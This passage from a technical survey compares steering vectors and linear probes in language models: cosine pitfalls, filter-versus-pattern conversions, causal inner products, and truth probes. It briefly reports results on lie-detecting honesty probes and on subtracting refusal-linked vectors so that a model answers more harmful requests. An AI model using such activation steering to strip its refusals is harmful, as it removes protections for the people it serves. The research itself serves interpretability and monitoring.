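Steering towards sad, the only separate direction, produced sad speech, whereas steering towards anger or surprise mostly produced speech that the classifier labelled happy. Kuli concludes that the leads predict which emotions can be steered. Happy doesn't fit this very well, because it had the smallest lead and steering towards it still appeared to work. Perhaps the three similar directions all push towards a sound that the classifier labels happy, in which case only steering towards happy could look successful.

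Moshi also accounts for part of the failure with anger, since angry recordings kept only 40% of their anger score when it re-rendered them without steering. Sad steering probably didn't score higher than real sadness on a fair comparison. The 0.448 for real sad recordings comes from a set that includes quiet clips, while those with as much voiced audio as the steered ones scored 0.720. The pattern is encouraging for the split-half comparison, but the evidence is thin because it covers only four emotions in one model.

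Moshi's directions for angry and surprised speech are similar, but a linear probe at layer 24 distinguished the two emotions with 87.5% accuracy on speakers it had not been trained on. Two mean differences can therefore have a high cosine even when the model represents two concepts that a different readout can separate.

### Similarity from a shared baseline

All of Kuli's directions start from the mean for neutral speech, and a common starting point creates similarity by itself. If the means for neutral speech and two unrelated emotions are equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle. The two emotion directions are the sides that meet at the neutral corner, where the angle is 60 degrees, so their cosine similarity is 0.5.

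The same result follows from the algebra. If the class means a and b and the baseline n are mutually perpendicular and all have length L, then

(a − n)·(b − n) = a·b − a·n − n·b + n·n = L²

Each difference has length √2·L, so the cosine is L²/(2L²) = 0.5. With a shared baseline, we can expect a cosine near 0.5 even for unrelated classes, so the reference of 1/√d is far too low.

If two classes both lie at distance D from the baseline and at distance E from each other, the cosine between their directions is 1 − E²/(2D²). At the corrected cosine of 0.92, the means of angry and surprised speech would be about 0.4 times as far from each other as from neutral speech. If all three means were equally far apart, the cosine would be only 0.5, so the shared baseline cannot account for all of the similarity. Part of what the two directions share does seem to be a move away from neutral. Steering towards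 anger, happiness or surprise cut the classifier's neutral score from 0.635 to below 0.05, while random vectors of the same length barely changed it.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) subtracts the mean of all the class means instead of a neutral baseline. This changes the expected cosine for unrelated classes, but not to zero. If K class means are equally far from one another, their directions from the common centre have pairwise cosines of −1/(K − 1). With five classes that is −0.25, so a cosine of 0.2 is 0.45 above the value expected for unrelated classes.

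Another repair is to project out the component that the finished directions share. Kuli tried this, and removing the whole component changed the cosine between angry and happy from 0.69 to −0.56, but the angry direction no longer produced anger, with a score of 0.016. Removing half of the component raised the anger score from 0.184 to 0.288 and halved the competing happy score, but it made surprise worse. The shared component appears to be part of what makes angry speech sound angry, so removing it to lower the cosine may also remove some of the concept.

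Offsets distort cosines in other comparisons as well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examines matching a unit to a concept by the cosine between the unit's activations and the concept's labels over many inputs. Adding the same constant to every activation ruined the matches, even though the next layer could absorb the constant without changing the output. The paper recommends correlation instead, which subtracts the mean first.

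### Thresholds are not transitive

Suppose a published honesty vector z has a cosine of 0.8 with each of two new vectors, x and y, all of length one. Each new vector consists of a part along z and a part perpendicular to it:

x = 0.8z + 0.6p, y = 0.8z + 0.6q

If unit vectors x and y each have a cosine of 0.8 with a unit vector z, then x = 0.8z + 0.6p and y = 0.8z + 0.6q, where p and q are unit vectors perpendicular to z. The second coefficient is 0.6 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Multiplying out gives x·y = 0.64 + 0.36(p·q). The cosine between p and q ranges from −1 to 1, so the cosine between x and y ranges from 0.28 to 1. When z is (1, 0), the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) reach the lower limit.

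For any two cosines with a common third vector, Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives the tightest possible lower bound:

cos(x, y) ≥ cos(x, z)·cos(y, z) − √[(1 − cos²(x, z))(1 − cos²(y, z))]

If x and y each have a cosine of 0.7 with z, the lower bound on their cosine with each other is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so they can be orthogonal. To guarantee that x and y have a cosine of at least 0.8, each would need a cosine of about 0.95 with z. The bound is weaker for longer chains, and after three links of 0.8 the endpoints can have a cosine of −0.35.

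A cosine threshold can give inconsistent matches between real vectors. In Gemma-3 12B, Nguyen and colleagues built one acknowledgement vector for each kind of hint. The vector for hints that appeal to a Stanford professor had a cosine of 0.65 with the vector for hints in the prompt's metadata and 0.82 with the vector for unethical insider tips, but the metadata and insider-tip vectors had a cosine of only 0.49. A threshold of 0.6 would count the professor vector as representing the same concept as each of the other two, but would count those two as representing different concepts. The three vectors also come from layers 15, 12 and 41, which adds the problem of comparing across layers that Yao and colleagues raised.

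### The objection that cosine depends on coordinates

The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. If we measure the first coordinate in units a third as large, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8 even though the things they describe haven't changed.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that rescaling coordinates can make cosines arbitrary in a simple model of the kind used to recommend films or products. The model represents each user and each item as a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from their dot product. Multiplying a coordinate by 3 in every user vector and dividing it by 3 in every item vector leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. Under one common training objective, all such rescalings are equally good solutions. In an extreme case,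 one of them gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

Neural networks have a similar freedom in their choice of coordinates. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied an invertible matrix to the hidden activations of a small digit classifier and its inverse to the weights that read them. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain suggests fixing the coordinates by convention, for instance by rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction. Taking cosines after this rescaling is equivalent to using a Mahalanobis cosine. Another proposal, the causal inner product, bases the geometry on the model's outputs.

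*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the problem is real but limited to vectors that were not normalised to unit length, because a model trained on normalised vectors cannot stretch them. Residual-stream activations don't have a fixed length, so this argument doesn't cover them directly. But many transformers divide each activation by its ordinary length, up to a constant, before passing it to a layer. An arbitrary stretch would change that length, so compensating for it would require changing the normalisation step as well as the weights. This is some reason to use the ordinary dot product in a trained transformer, but it doesn't show that the angle between two vectors measures how similar their meanings are.

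Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) accept in *Who's asking?* that cosine similarity is a poor measure of meaning in general, but argue that it is justified for steering vectors because models represent many concepts linearly. Linearity does make it reasonable to compare directions, but it doesn't determine which coordinates to use. An invertible linear map still represents each concept as a direction, but it can change the angles between those directions and therefore their cosine similarities.

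Their own measurements in Llama 2 13B also show cosine similarity reflecting something other than meaning. They built a vector for refusing requests and an opposite one for fulfilling them, both from yes-or-no questions answered "Yes". The two vectors had a very high cosine in the early layers, up to layer 7. Among vectors for the user's personality, such as altruistic or selfish, similarity depended heavily on whether the answer during extraction was "Yes" or "No". When the answer was always "Yes", the personality vectors separated by their effect on refusal from the middle layers on. So cosine worked better when the format was constant, much as reassigning letters helped Gao and colleagues.

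### Whether cosine predicts effects

At layer 13, Ghandeharioun and colleagues found a cosine of 0.88 between the vectors for a selfish user and for refusal. The model answered 39% of harmful requests without steering. Subtracting the selfish-user vector raised this to 53%, but subtracting the refusal vector raised it only to 42%. The two vectors may have had different lengths, which would account for some of the gap, but the high cosine still did not mean that they were interchangeable for steering.

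In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested the link between cosine and effect more systematically. They used three models that generate both text and images from the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they extracted one vector from 100 pairs of contrasting sentences and another from 100 pairs of contrasting images, then added each vector while the model generated the other medium. They measured recovery, which is the transferred vector's steering success divided by the success of the vector extracted from the medium being steered. Another language model judged steering success.

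Over 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was 0.38, and the ordinary correlation was 0.22. For individual models and directions of transfer, the rank correlation ranged from −0.27 to 0.76. Some of this spread arises because recovery is a ratio, which becomes erratic when the native effect in the denominator is weak. When Zeng and colleagues measured only the transferred vector's success instead of recovery, all six rank correlations were positive, but five were too weak to rule out chance.

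The middle layers of UniAR, the model in which transfer worked best, show why cosine similarity predicts transfer so loosely. Steering with an eighth concept, left versus right, worked too poorly to be informative.

| Concept | Cosine between text and image vectors | Recovery, text vector on images | Recovery, image vector on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
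| Age | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depth | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Size | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

The colour vectors have the highest cosine, yet the image vector recovers less than half of the native effect on text. The depth vectors are nearly orthogonal but transfer well both ways. Noise can't explain the low cosine for depth, because all of UniAR's vectors had a split-half cosine of at least 0.91. However, the halves shared templates and image-editing tools, which makes them an easier test than Kuli's change of speakers. Transferred vectors also usually needed larger doses, and recovery is measured over each vector's own range of strengths, so two vectors can have similar recovery without being equally potent.

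In Liquid, another of the three models, the emotion vectors had a cosine of 0.02 and a recovery of 1.03 on images. This result is weaker evidence than it seems because Liquid's image vector for emotion was unstable across halves and its image vectors generally steered images poorly.

Nguyen and colleagues report a similar result for acknowledgement vectors built in four ways, two using mean differences and two using optimisation. No mean-difference vector had a cosine above 0.04 in absolute value with an optimised one, but they describe the effects as comparable. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because the cosines and the close agreement in effects come from vectors for different question sets. The cosines are for GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where steering Gemma-3 12B with the contrastive vector raised acknowledgement by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. With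 vectors for the other question set, all four methods raised it by between 24 and 28 points.

They also found that acknowledgement vectors from different question sets in Qwen-3.5 9B had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance, even though steering had little effect. A common direction there may represent something real that the model doesn't use to decide what to write, or it may represent only what the texts in the three datasets had in common.

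### What a cosine can rule in or out

Two directions from the same layer and the same kind of contrast are different if their cosine is clearly below the split-half agreement of both. The sad and angry directions in Moshi meet this condition. Different directions may still have similar effects, as the depth vectors in UniAR do, so a low cosine cannot rule out that both are useful for controlling one concept.

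When the cosine between two directions is as high as their split-half agreement, the data don't distinguish them. This is weaker than showing that they are the same, because noise lowers split-half agreement and makes the test easier to pass. In Moshi, the directions for angry and surprise come close to passing, even though the probe separates them easily. A pass is more convincing when split-half agreement is above 0.9 and the cosine is well above what a shared baseline would produce.

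Two directions with a very high cosine can still score the same activation differently. Two unit vectors with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so their scores on an activation h can differ by up to √(2 − 2c) times the length of h. At a cosine of 0.99, that is 14% of the activation's length, which may exceed the gap in scores between examples with and without the concept. In steering, the small component that differs can be responsible for the effect, as it was for the letter effect in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

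These references work best when both vectors come from the same method. A probe and a mean difference for the same concept can point in different directions even with unlimited data, so the split-half agreement of each is a poor guide to how high the cosine between them should be.

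## Reading a concept and changing it: why probes and mean differences diverge

A probe and a mean difference for the same concept diverge because the probe's weights w are used to score an activation h as w·h, while the mean difference Δμ is a displacement of activations. A concept's reading direction is the vector that best detects it, and its writing direction is the vector that best changes it.

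Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is c + n, where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is noise. The second coordinate is n/10. Only the first coordinate depends on the concept, so the mean difference is Δμ = (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −10), because its output is c + n − 10·(n/10) = c. The cosine between the two vectors is about 0.1. The probe's large weight on the second coordinate cancels the noise and lets it detect the concept perfectly, but steering with (1, −10) mostly changes that coordinate, which doesn't depend on the concept.

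### The best detector for two groups

In general, the best probe depends on how activations vary among examples with the same label. The within-class covariance matrix Σ_W records this variation. The average scores of the two groups differ by w·Δμ, and the scores within a group have variance wᵀΣ_W w. The Fisher discriminant is the w that maximises

J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w)

To find it, substitute u = Σ_W^(1/2) w, which gives J = (u·Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ)² / |u|². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when u is parallel to Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ. Converting back to w gives, up to scale,

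w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ

If each group follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than the projection onto the inverse covariance times the difference in means, and a logistic probe trained on unlimited data finds the same direction.

For example, let Σ_W = diag(1, 100) and Δμ = (1, 3). The groups differ three times as much in the second coordinate as in the first, but the second is also ten times as noisy. The discriminant divides each difference by its variance, so w = (1/1, 3/100) = (1, 0.03). Its cosine with Δμ is

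(1·1 + 0.03·3) / (1.0005 × 3.162) ≈ 0.34

With Gaussian groups, w detects the concept with an AUROC of 0.77, while Δμ reaches only 0.59. But moving along w from the average example without the concept never reaches the average example with it, because w has almost no component along the second coordinate, where the two averages differ most.

The probe and mean-difference directions coincide only when Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ_W, which is always true if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so we should expect the two to diverge.

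### Turning a probe back into a displacement

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call the probe a filter and the displacement a pattern. They trace the distinction to a 2014 neuroimaging paper by Stefan Haufe and colleagues, which also shows how to convert a filter into a pattern by multiplying w by Σ_h, the total covariance of the activations over both groups. The product Σ_h w is the covariance between each coordinate of h and the probe's score, so it describes how activations tend to change when the score rises.

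If a fraction π of the examples have the concept, the total covariance is the within-class part plus a part due to the gap between the groups:

Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

Multiplying this by w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ gives

Σ_h w = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ] Δμ

The bracket is a positive number, so Σ_h w points in the same direction as Δμ. In the example, with groups of equal size, Σ_h has rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 102.25). Multiplying it by (1, 0.03) gives (1.2725, 3.8175), which is 1.2725 times (1, 3). This multiplication raises the cosine with Δμ from 0.34 to 1.

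So if one team publishes a probe and another a mean difference, they should convert the vectors to one type before comparing them. They can turn the probe into a displacement with Σ_h, or the mean difference into a probe with Σ_W⁻¹. When the match isn't exact, these two routes give different cosines. A Mahalanobis cosine avoids having to choose between them:

w·Δμ / √[(wᵀΣ_W w)(ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ)]

This measure divides the probe's separation of the groups, in standard deviations, by the best separation any linear probe could achieve. It stays the same if the activations are expressed in other coordinates, so it also avoids the problem Yao and colleagues raised about the ordinary cosine.

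The conversion is exact only for the best probe. In the same example, the probe (1, 0) ignores the second coordinate, yet its AUROC is 0.76, compared with 0.77 for the best probe. Multiplying it by Σ_h gives (1.25, 0.75), whose cosine with Δμ is only 0.76. The Mahalanobis cosine between (1, 0) and Δμ is 0.96. A probe can therefore detect the concept almost as well as the best probe and still convert into a displacement rather different from Δμ.

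Real probes are rarely the exact optimum. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ_W has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker point out that, as regularisation weakens, a logistic probe that can separate its training examples perfectly tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the groups, which may not be the Fisher discriminant. The covariance also has to come from the kind of text the probe was trained on, since other texts may vary differently.

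Even an exact conversion keeps any confounds in the extraction data, and it doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

### Where probing and steering work best

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark compared trained truth probes with mean differences and found that the mean difference could be the better vector for intervening, even though a probe is fitted for accuracy. AxBench later found that the two methods could detect concepts about equally well but steer differently. These comparisons test only two fixed vectors, so they don't show whether a direction between them would work better.

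To find out, Sadeghi and Becker define a family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects almost fully for the covariance, as the Fisher discriminant does. When λ is very large, λI swamps Σ_W and w_λ points along Δμ. They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-dimensional example, τ is 50.5, and setting λ = τ raises the cosine with Δμ from 0.34 to 0.90.

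With thousands of dimensions and too few examples to invert Σ_W, the small-λ end of the family approaches the part of Δμ orthogonal to every direction in which the training examples vary within their groups, rather than the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker therefore draw conclusions only about this family, not about every trained probe.

The experiments tested 13 values of λ, plus Δμ itself, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they used answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews and measured how much steering changed the log-odds of the next word being positive rather than negative.

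They set each direction's steering strength so that every direction had the same side effects on neutral text. To measure side effects, they ran the model on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, with and without steering, and computed the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its two next-token distributions, which is zero if the predictions don't change. For each model and concept, the target was the divergence that the mean difference produced at a standard strength. They measured every direction's steering effect at the strength that reached this target.

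The table gives the range of λ that worked best for each task. Its last four columns give steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The "best choice" is the direction that steered best on one part of the data, with its effect measured on another part.

| Concept and model | Best λ, probing | Best λ, steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts | Effect of best choice | Effect of best choice, matched texts |
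|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

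In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean differences had 0.60 to 0.89. The direction at λ = τ detected truthfulness very well but had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Gemma's mean difference detected truthfulness little better than guessing (AUROC 0.596), but adding it clearly changed which answers the model favoured.

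The separation also held at 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, in a sweep over ten depths with six directions at each. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. The rule was slightly lenient, because it let the best ranges for probing and steering overlap as long as the steering range lay further towards Δμ, but the ranges didn't overlap in 55 of the 59. The separation also held when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering. When they rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, the separation held in the four cases where rotation could reach the budget.

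Assuming that only the part of the push along Δμ changes the model's behaviour explains most of the pattern. The effect of w_λ should then be its cosine with Δμ, multiplied by how much harder one can push along w_λ within the budget. Across the family, this prediction correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, though, some intermediate directions steered more strongly than predicted, so part of their effect came from components perpendicular to Δμ.

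Exactly where steering works best is less clear. In the main runs, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. But the probe was fitted on up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The 1.87 for truthfulness in Gemma is also less impressive than it looks, because removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's effect to a third of its earlier size.

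A third concept, whether the model's sampled answers to a question include a correct one, was a partial exception. Sadeghi and Becker steered towards "unknown" to make the models decline to answer. On questions where the models gave wrong and inconsistent answers, the best probe had 73% to 100% of the mean difference's effect. In Qwen and Gemma, the two directions steered about equally well. A direction that reads a concept can therefore also be used to change it, but whether it works has to be checked.

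The evidence covers three models, and the main measurements are shifts in likelihood, which may not change the model's answer. The budget controls disruption only on neutral text. Still, these results make it hard to treat a low cosine between a probe and a mean difference as evidence of two concepts. The cosine with Δμ was only 0.25 to 0.46 at the probe end of the family, even though each w_λ came from the same examples, labels and means.

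### A training penalty on Waterbirds

Vision researchers have used a different test of which direction describes a change in a concept. Fel and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell landbirds from waterbirds on images where every landbird had a land background and every waterbird had a water background. The labels therefore didn't determine whether the classifiers should use the bird or the background. To make them use the bird, Fel and colleagues added a penalty that applied whenever a classifier's output depended on the direction for the background.

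If changing the background moves an activation by δ, the output of a linear readout r changes by r·δ. The penalty therefore has to use the displacement δ, because the output stays the same only if r·δ = 0, and making r perpendicular to a background probe doesn't guarantee that. In the two-dimensional example, r = (−0.03, 1) is perpendicular to the probe (1, 0.03), but its output still changes by 2.97 when the activation moves by Δμ = (1, 3).

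Fel and colleagues estimated the displacement from 64 birds, each pasted onto both kinds of background. They also used continuum regression to try a series of directions from the filter to the pattern. Results improved steadily as the directions got closer to the pattern, and the mean difference beat the probes they tested. In a fully trainable DINOv2, a large vision model, penalties along the mean difference at the last layer raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%.

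This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's results, even though one intervention changes activations while the model runs and the other changes the model's weights. The paired images especially favour the mean difference, because they remove most other possible differences between the groups.

### Carrying directions into another model

The difference between the two types matters even more across models, whose activations may have different numbers of dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker connected each pair of models with a linear map fitted on neutral text, without using any concept labels:

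h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + b

A displacement δ in model A becomes M_AB δ in model B, since the constant b cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. A probe has to travel differently. To apply A's probe to an activation from B, first translate the activation back into A with the reverse map M_BA, then take the score:

w·(M_BA h_B) = (M_BAᵀ w)·h_B

So the probe becomes M_BAᵀ w. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the reverse map M_BA separately, because M_AB has no inverse when the two models have different widths.

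The three models make six ordered pairs, which gives twelve cases across the two concepts. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference. This share was lower than the probe's in 11 of the 12 cases.

This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is not conclusive. Under the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine of the twelve pairs were inconclusive. AUROC also understates losses near its maximum. When they converted it to the number of standard deviations separating the groups, the probes kept only 65% to 79% of that separation, and did better than steering in nine pairs. The maps fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral texts, so they may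 account for some of the lost steering effect. The twelve pairs also aren't independent tests, because they share three models.

Directions could stop working when transferred with the wrong rule. Gemma's mean differences kept 62% to 81% of the steering effect in Llama and Qwen when transferred as displacements, but at most 7% when transferred as probes. Probes transferred into Gemma as displacements performed at or near chance.

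The sentiment results also show that cosine can mislead even when comparing two mean differences. The mean differences from Llama and Qwen, when transferred to Gemma, had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own. Yet they steered Gemma with 72% and 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector. Sadeghi and Becker think this is because most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment. The transferred vectors pointed away from those directions but aligned with Gemma's covariance-adjusted directions, with cosines of up to 0.64 when both sides used the same λ.

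### The causal inner product

All of these conversions depend on a sample of activations. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, instead derive one from the model's final step. There, the model has a last activation λ(x) for the text x (here a vector, unrelated to the λ above) and a fixed vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. It assigns the next token probabilities proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are

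λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference between the two token vectors therefore works as a probe on λ(x). If other pairs, such as "woman" and "man", give parallel differences, their shared direction is a reading direction for gender. The corresponding writing direction is the direction in which λ(x) changes between texts that differ only in gender, such as those beginning "He is the monarch" and "She is the monarch".

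A good writing direction for gender should change gender and leave other concepts unchanged. Suppose the reading directions for gender and capitalisation are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both scores by 1, because its dot product with each reading direction is 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the capitalisation score unchanged. The writing direction for gender is therefore (1, −1), although the reading direction is (1, 0). Here the two differ because the reading directions for gender and capitalisation overlap, not because of noise.

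Park, Choe and Veitch call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely, as gender and capitalisation can in "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen". A causal inner product is one under which the reading directions of separable concepts are perpendicular. Written as uᵀMv for a matrix M, it also converts reading directions into writing directions:

writing direction = M × reading direction

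In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) is one such M. It makes (1, 0) and (1, 1) perpendicular, and it maps (1, 0) to (1, −1). Under this inner product, the reading and writing directions describe the same concept, so a low ordinary cosine between them is not evidence that they represent different concepts.

Finding M by listing thousands of concepts would be impractical, so Park, Choe and Veitch set M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the token vectors over the vocabulary. This assumes that there are enough separable concepts to span the whole space, and that their writing directions give uncorrelated scores for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a word is French should barely help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman.

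Even then, M isn't unique. One number per dimension remains free, and they set all of these to 1 without a principle for doing so. For the separable concepts that span the space, this choice only rescales the writing directions. But it changes the cosines between concepts that aren't separable from one another, such as English-to-French and English-to-Russian, and people are likely to compare related concepts like these.

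The formula multiplies by the inverse covariance of the token vectors that read the activations, while the Haufe conversion multiplies by the covariance of the activations themselves. Both give a vector that can be added to the activations. They would agree for every concept only if one covariance were proportional to the inverse of the other, and neither derivation guarantees this.

Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 and found that the word pairs for each concept pointed in roughly the same direction, except for the relation between a thing and its part. They converted the gender direction and added it to the last activation for "Long live the". At the highest strength, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. In their test contexts, the same direction raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but hardly changed those of "King" over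 "king".

They also report that most pairs of separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product. This is weaker support than the steering test, because unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this paper and a related one, argues that the orthogonality reported for categories and hierarchies appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

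The ordinary inner product may sometimes work well enough. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows, in a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction, that gradient descent can make independent concepts almost perpendicular under the ordinary inner product, even though nothing in the training objective favours it. That may be why steering along a reading direction often works.

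### A writing direction that depends on the text

A probe may not have one fixed writing direction at all. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe adding a probe's weights to an activation as a type mismatch, and propose a correction called dual steering. For a probe β, they take small steps Δλ in the last activation that satisfy

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ

where ε is a small number and the covariance weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it. Those probabilities depend on the text and change during steering, so the same probe calls for different displacements in different places. If the model is almost certain that the next word is "father" or "uncle", the covariance barely includes any difference between male and female words, and the equation may have no solution. In practice they add a small multiple of the identity matrix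 to make it solvable.

In one test, the aim was to change the verb Gemma-3-4B used to continue a sentence to the third person. Directly adding the probe moved probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Park, Nief and colleagues also note that even when the causal inner product holds the log-odds between chosen words constant, the probabilities of those words may still change because they depend on the whole vocabulary.

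In these experiments, directly adding a mean difference of activations often caused little leakage to unrelated words, although it could still reorder them. That fits the advantage of mean differences in the middle layers, where Sadeghi and Becker worked. Both theoretical treatments cover only the final layer, where researchers know exactly how activations determine the output. Most honesty and refusal directions come from the middle layers, where no comparable formula is available, so anyone who wants to steer with a probe there has to measure its effects.

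## Agreement of predictions on new data, tested on truth and honesty probes

When a probe is used as a detector, which texts it flags matters more than where its vector points. This suggests comparing two directions by their predictions. A direction v fit on dataset A and a direction w fit on dataset B count as the same if v predicts B's labels and w predicts A's labels, on examples used to fit neither.

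Each probe has to be tested on the other's dataset, because one may transfer when the other does not. Suppose that truth shifts coordinates 1 and 2 in dataset A but only coordinate 1 in dataset B. A probe fitted on B must use coordinate 1, which also works on A, but a probe fitted on A may rely mostly on coordinate 2, which is useless on B.

A transfer score also needs a ceiling and a floor. The natural ceiling is the AUROC of B's own probe on held-out examples from B. For the floor, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a classifier on the wording of the source statements, without activations, and applies it unchanged to the target dataset. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes, fitted on statements comparing numbers, scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where the wording classifier scored 0.49. The wording classifier scored 0.00 when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on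 "smaller than" statements, presumably because putting the bigger number first makes one kind true and the other false. The probe from a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07 on the same transfer, so it may have been detecting little more than the order of the numbers.

The new data must also differ in kind from the old, since Jayabahu's aliased truth probes passed every test on held-out ally trials.

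### Seven tasks and nearly orthogonal probes

Researchers disagree about whether language models have one truth direction or many. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue for many. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong, and they trained a logistic probe on each dataset to predict the mark from the activation at the end of the answer.

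Probes transferred between similar datasets, such as the trivia collections TriviaQA and NQ, but usually lost a lot of accuracy on other datasets. The cosine similarity between the TriviaQA and NQ probes was above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. Across pairs, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in how well probes transferred.

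Azizian and colleagues use the term "near-orthogonal" loosely, for cosines below 0.5. At Qwen's width of 3,584, even a cosine of 0.2 is far larger than expected by chance. They also fitted sparse probes, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and found that most pairs shared less than 15% of their nonzero coordinates, but I would not rely on that result.

When several coordinates carry the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two probes for the same concept can use different coordinates.

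### Negated statements

An older puzzle was why probes fitted on statements such as "Paris is in France" fail on negated ones such as "Paris is not in Australia". In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, t_G, separates true from false whatever the wording. The other, t_P, separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements. With τ = 1 for true and −1 for false, and p = 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated, the activation is roughly

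h = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, a probe along t_G + t_P gives a negated statement the score τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²), plus a constant. On negated statements, the probe works when t_G is longer than t_P, can't separate true from false when the lengths are equal, and swaps the two when t_P is longer. Fitting on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P from the mean difference. A detector built on the general direction, t_G, caught simple lies with 95% accuracy and more realistic ones with 82%.

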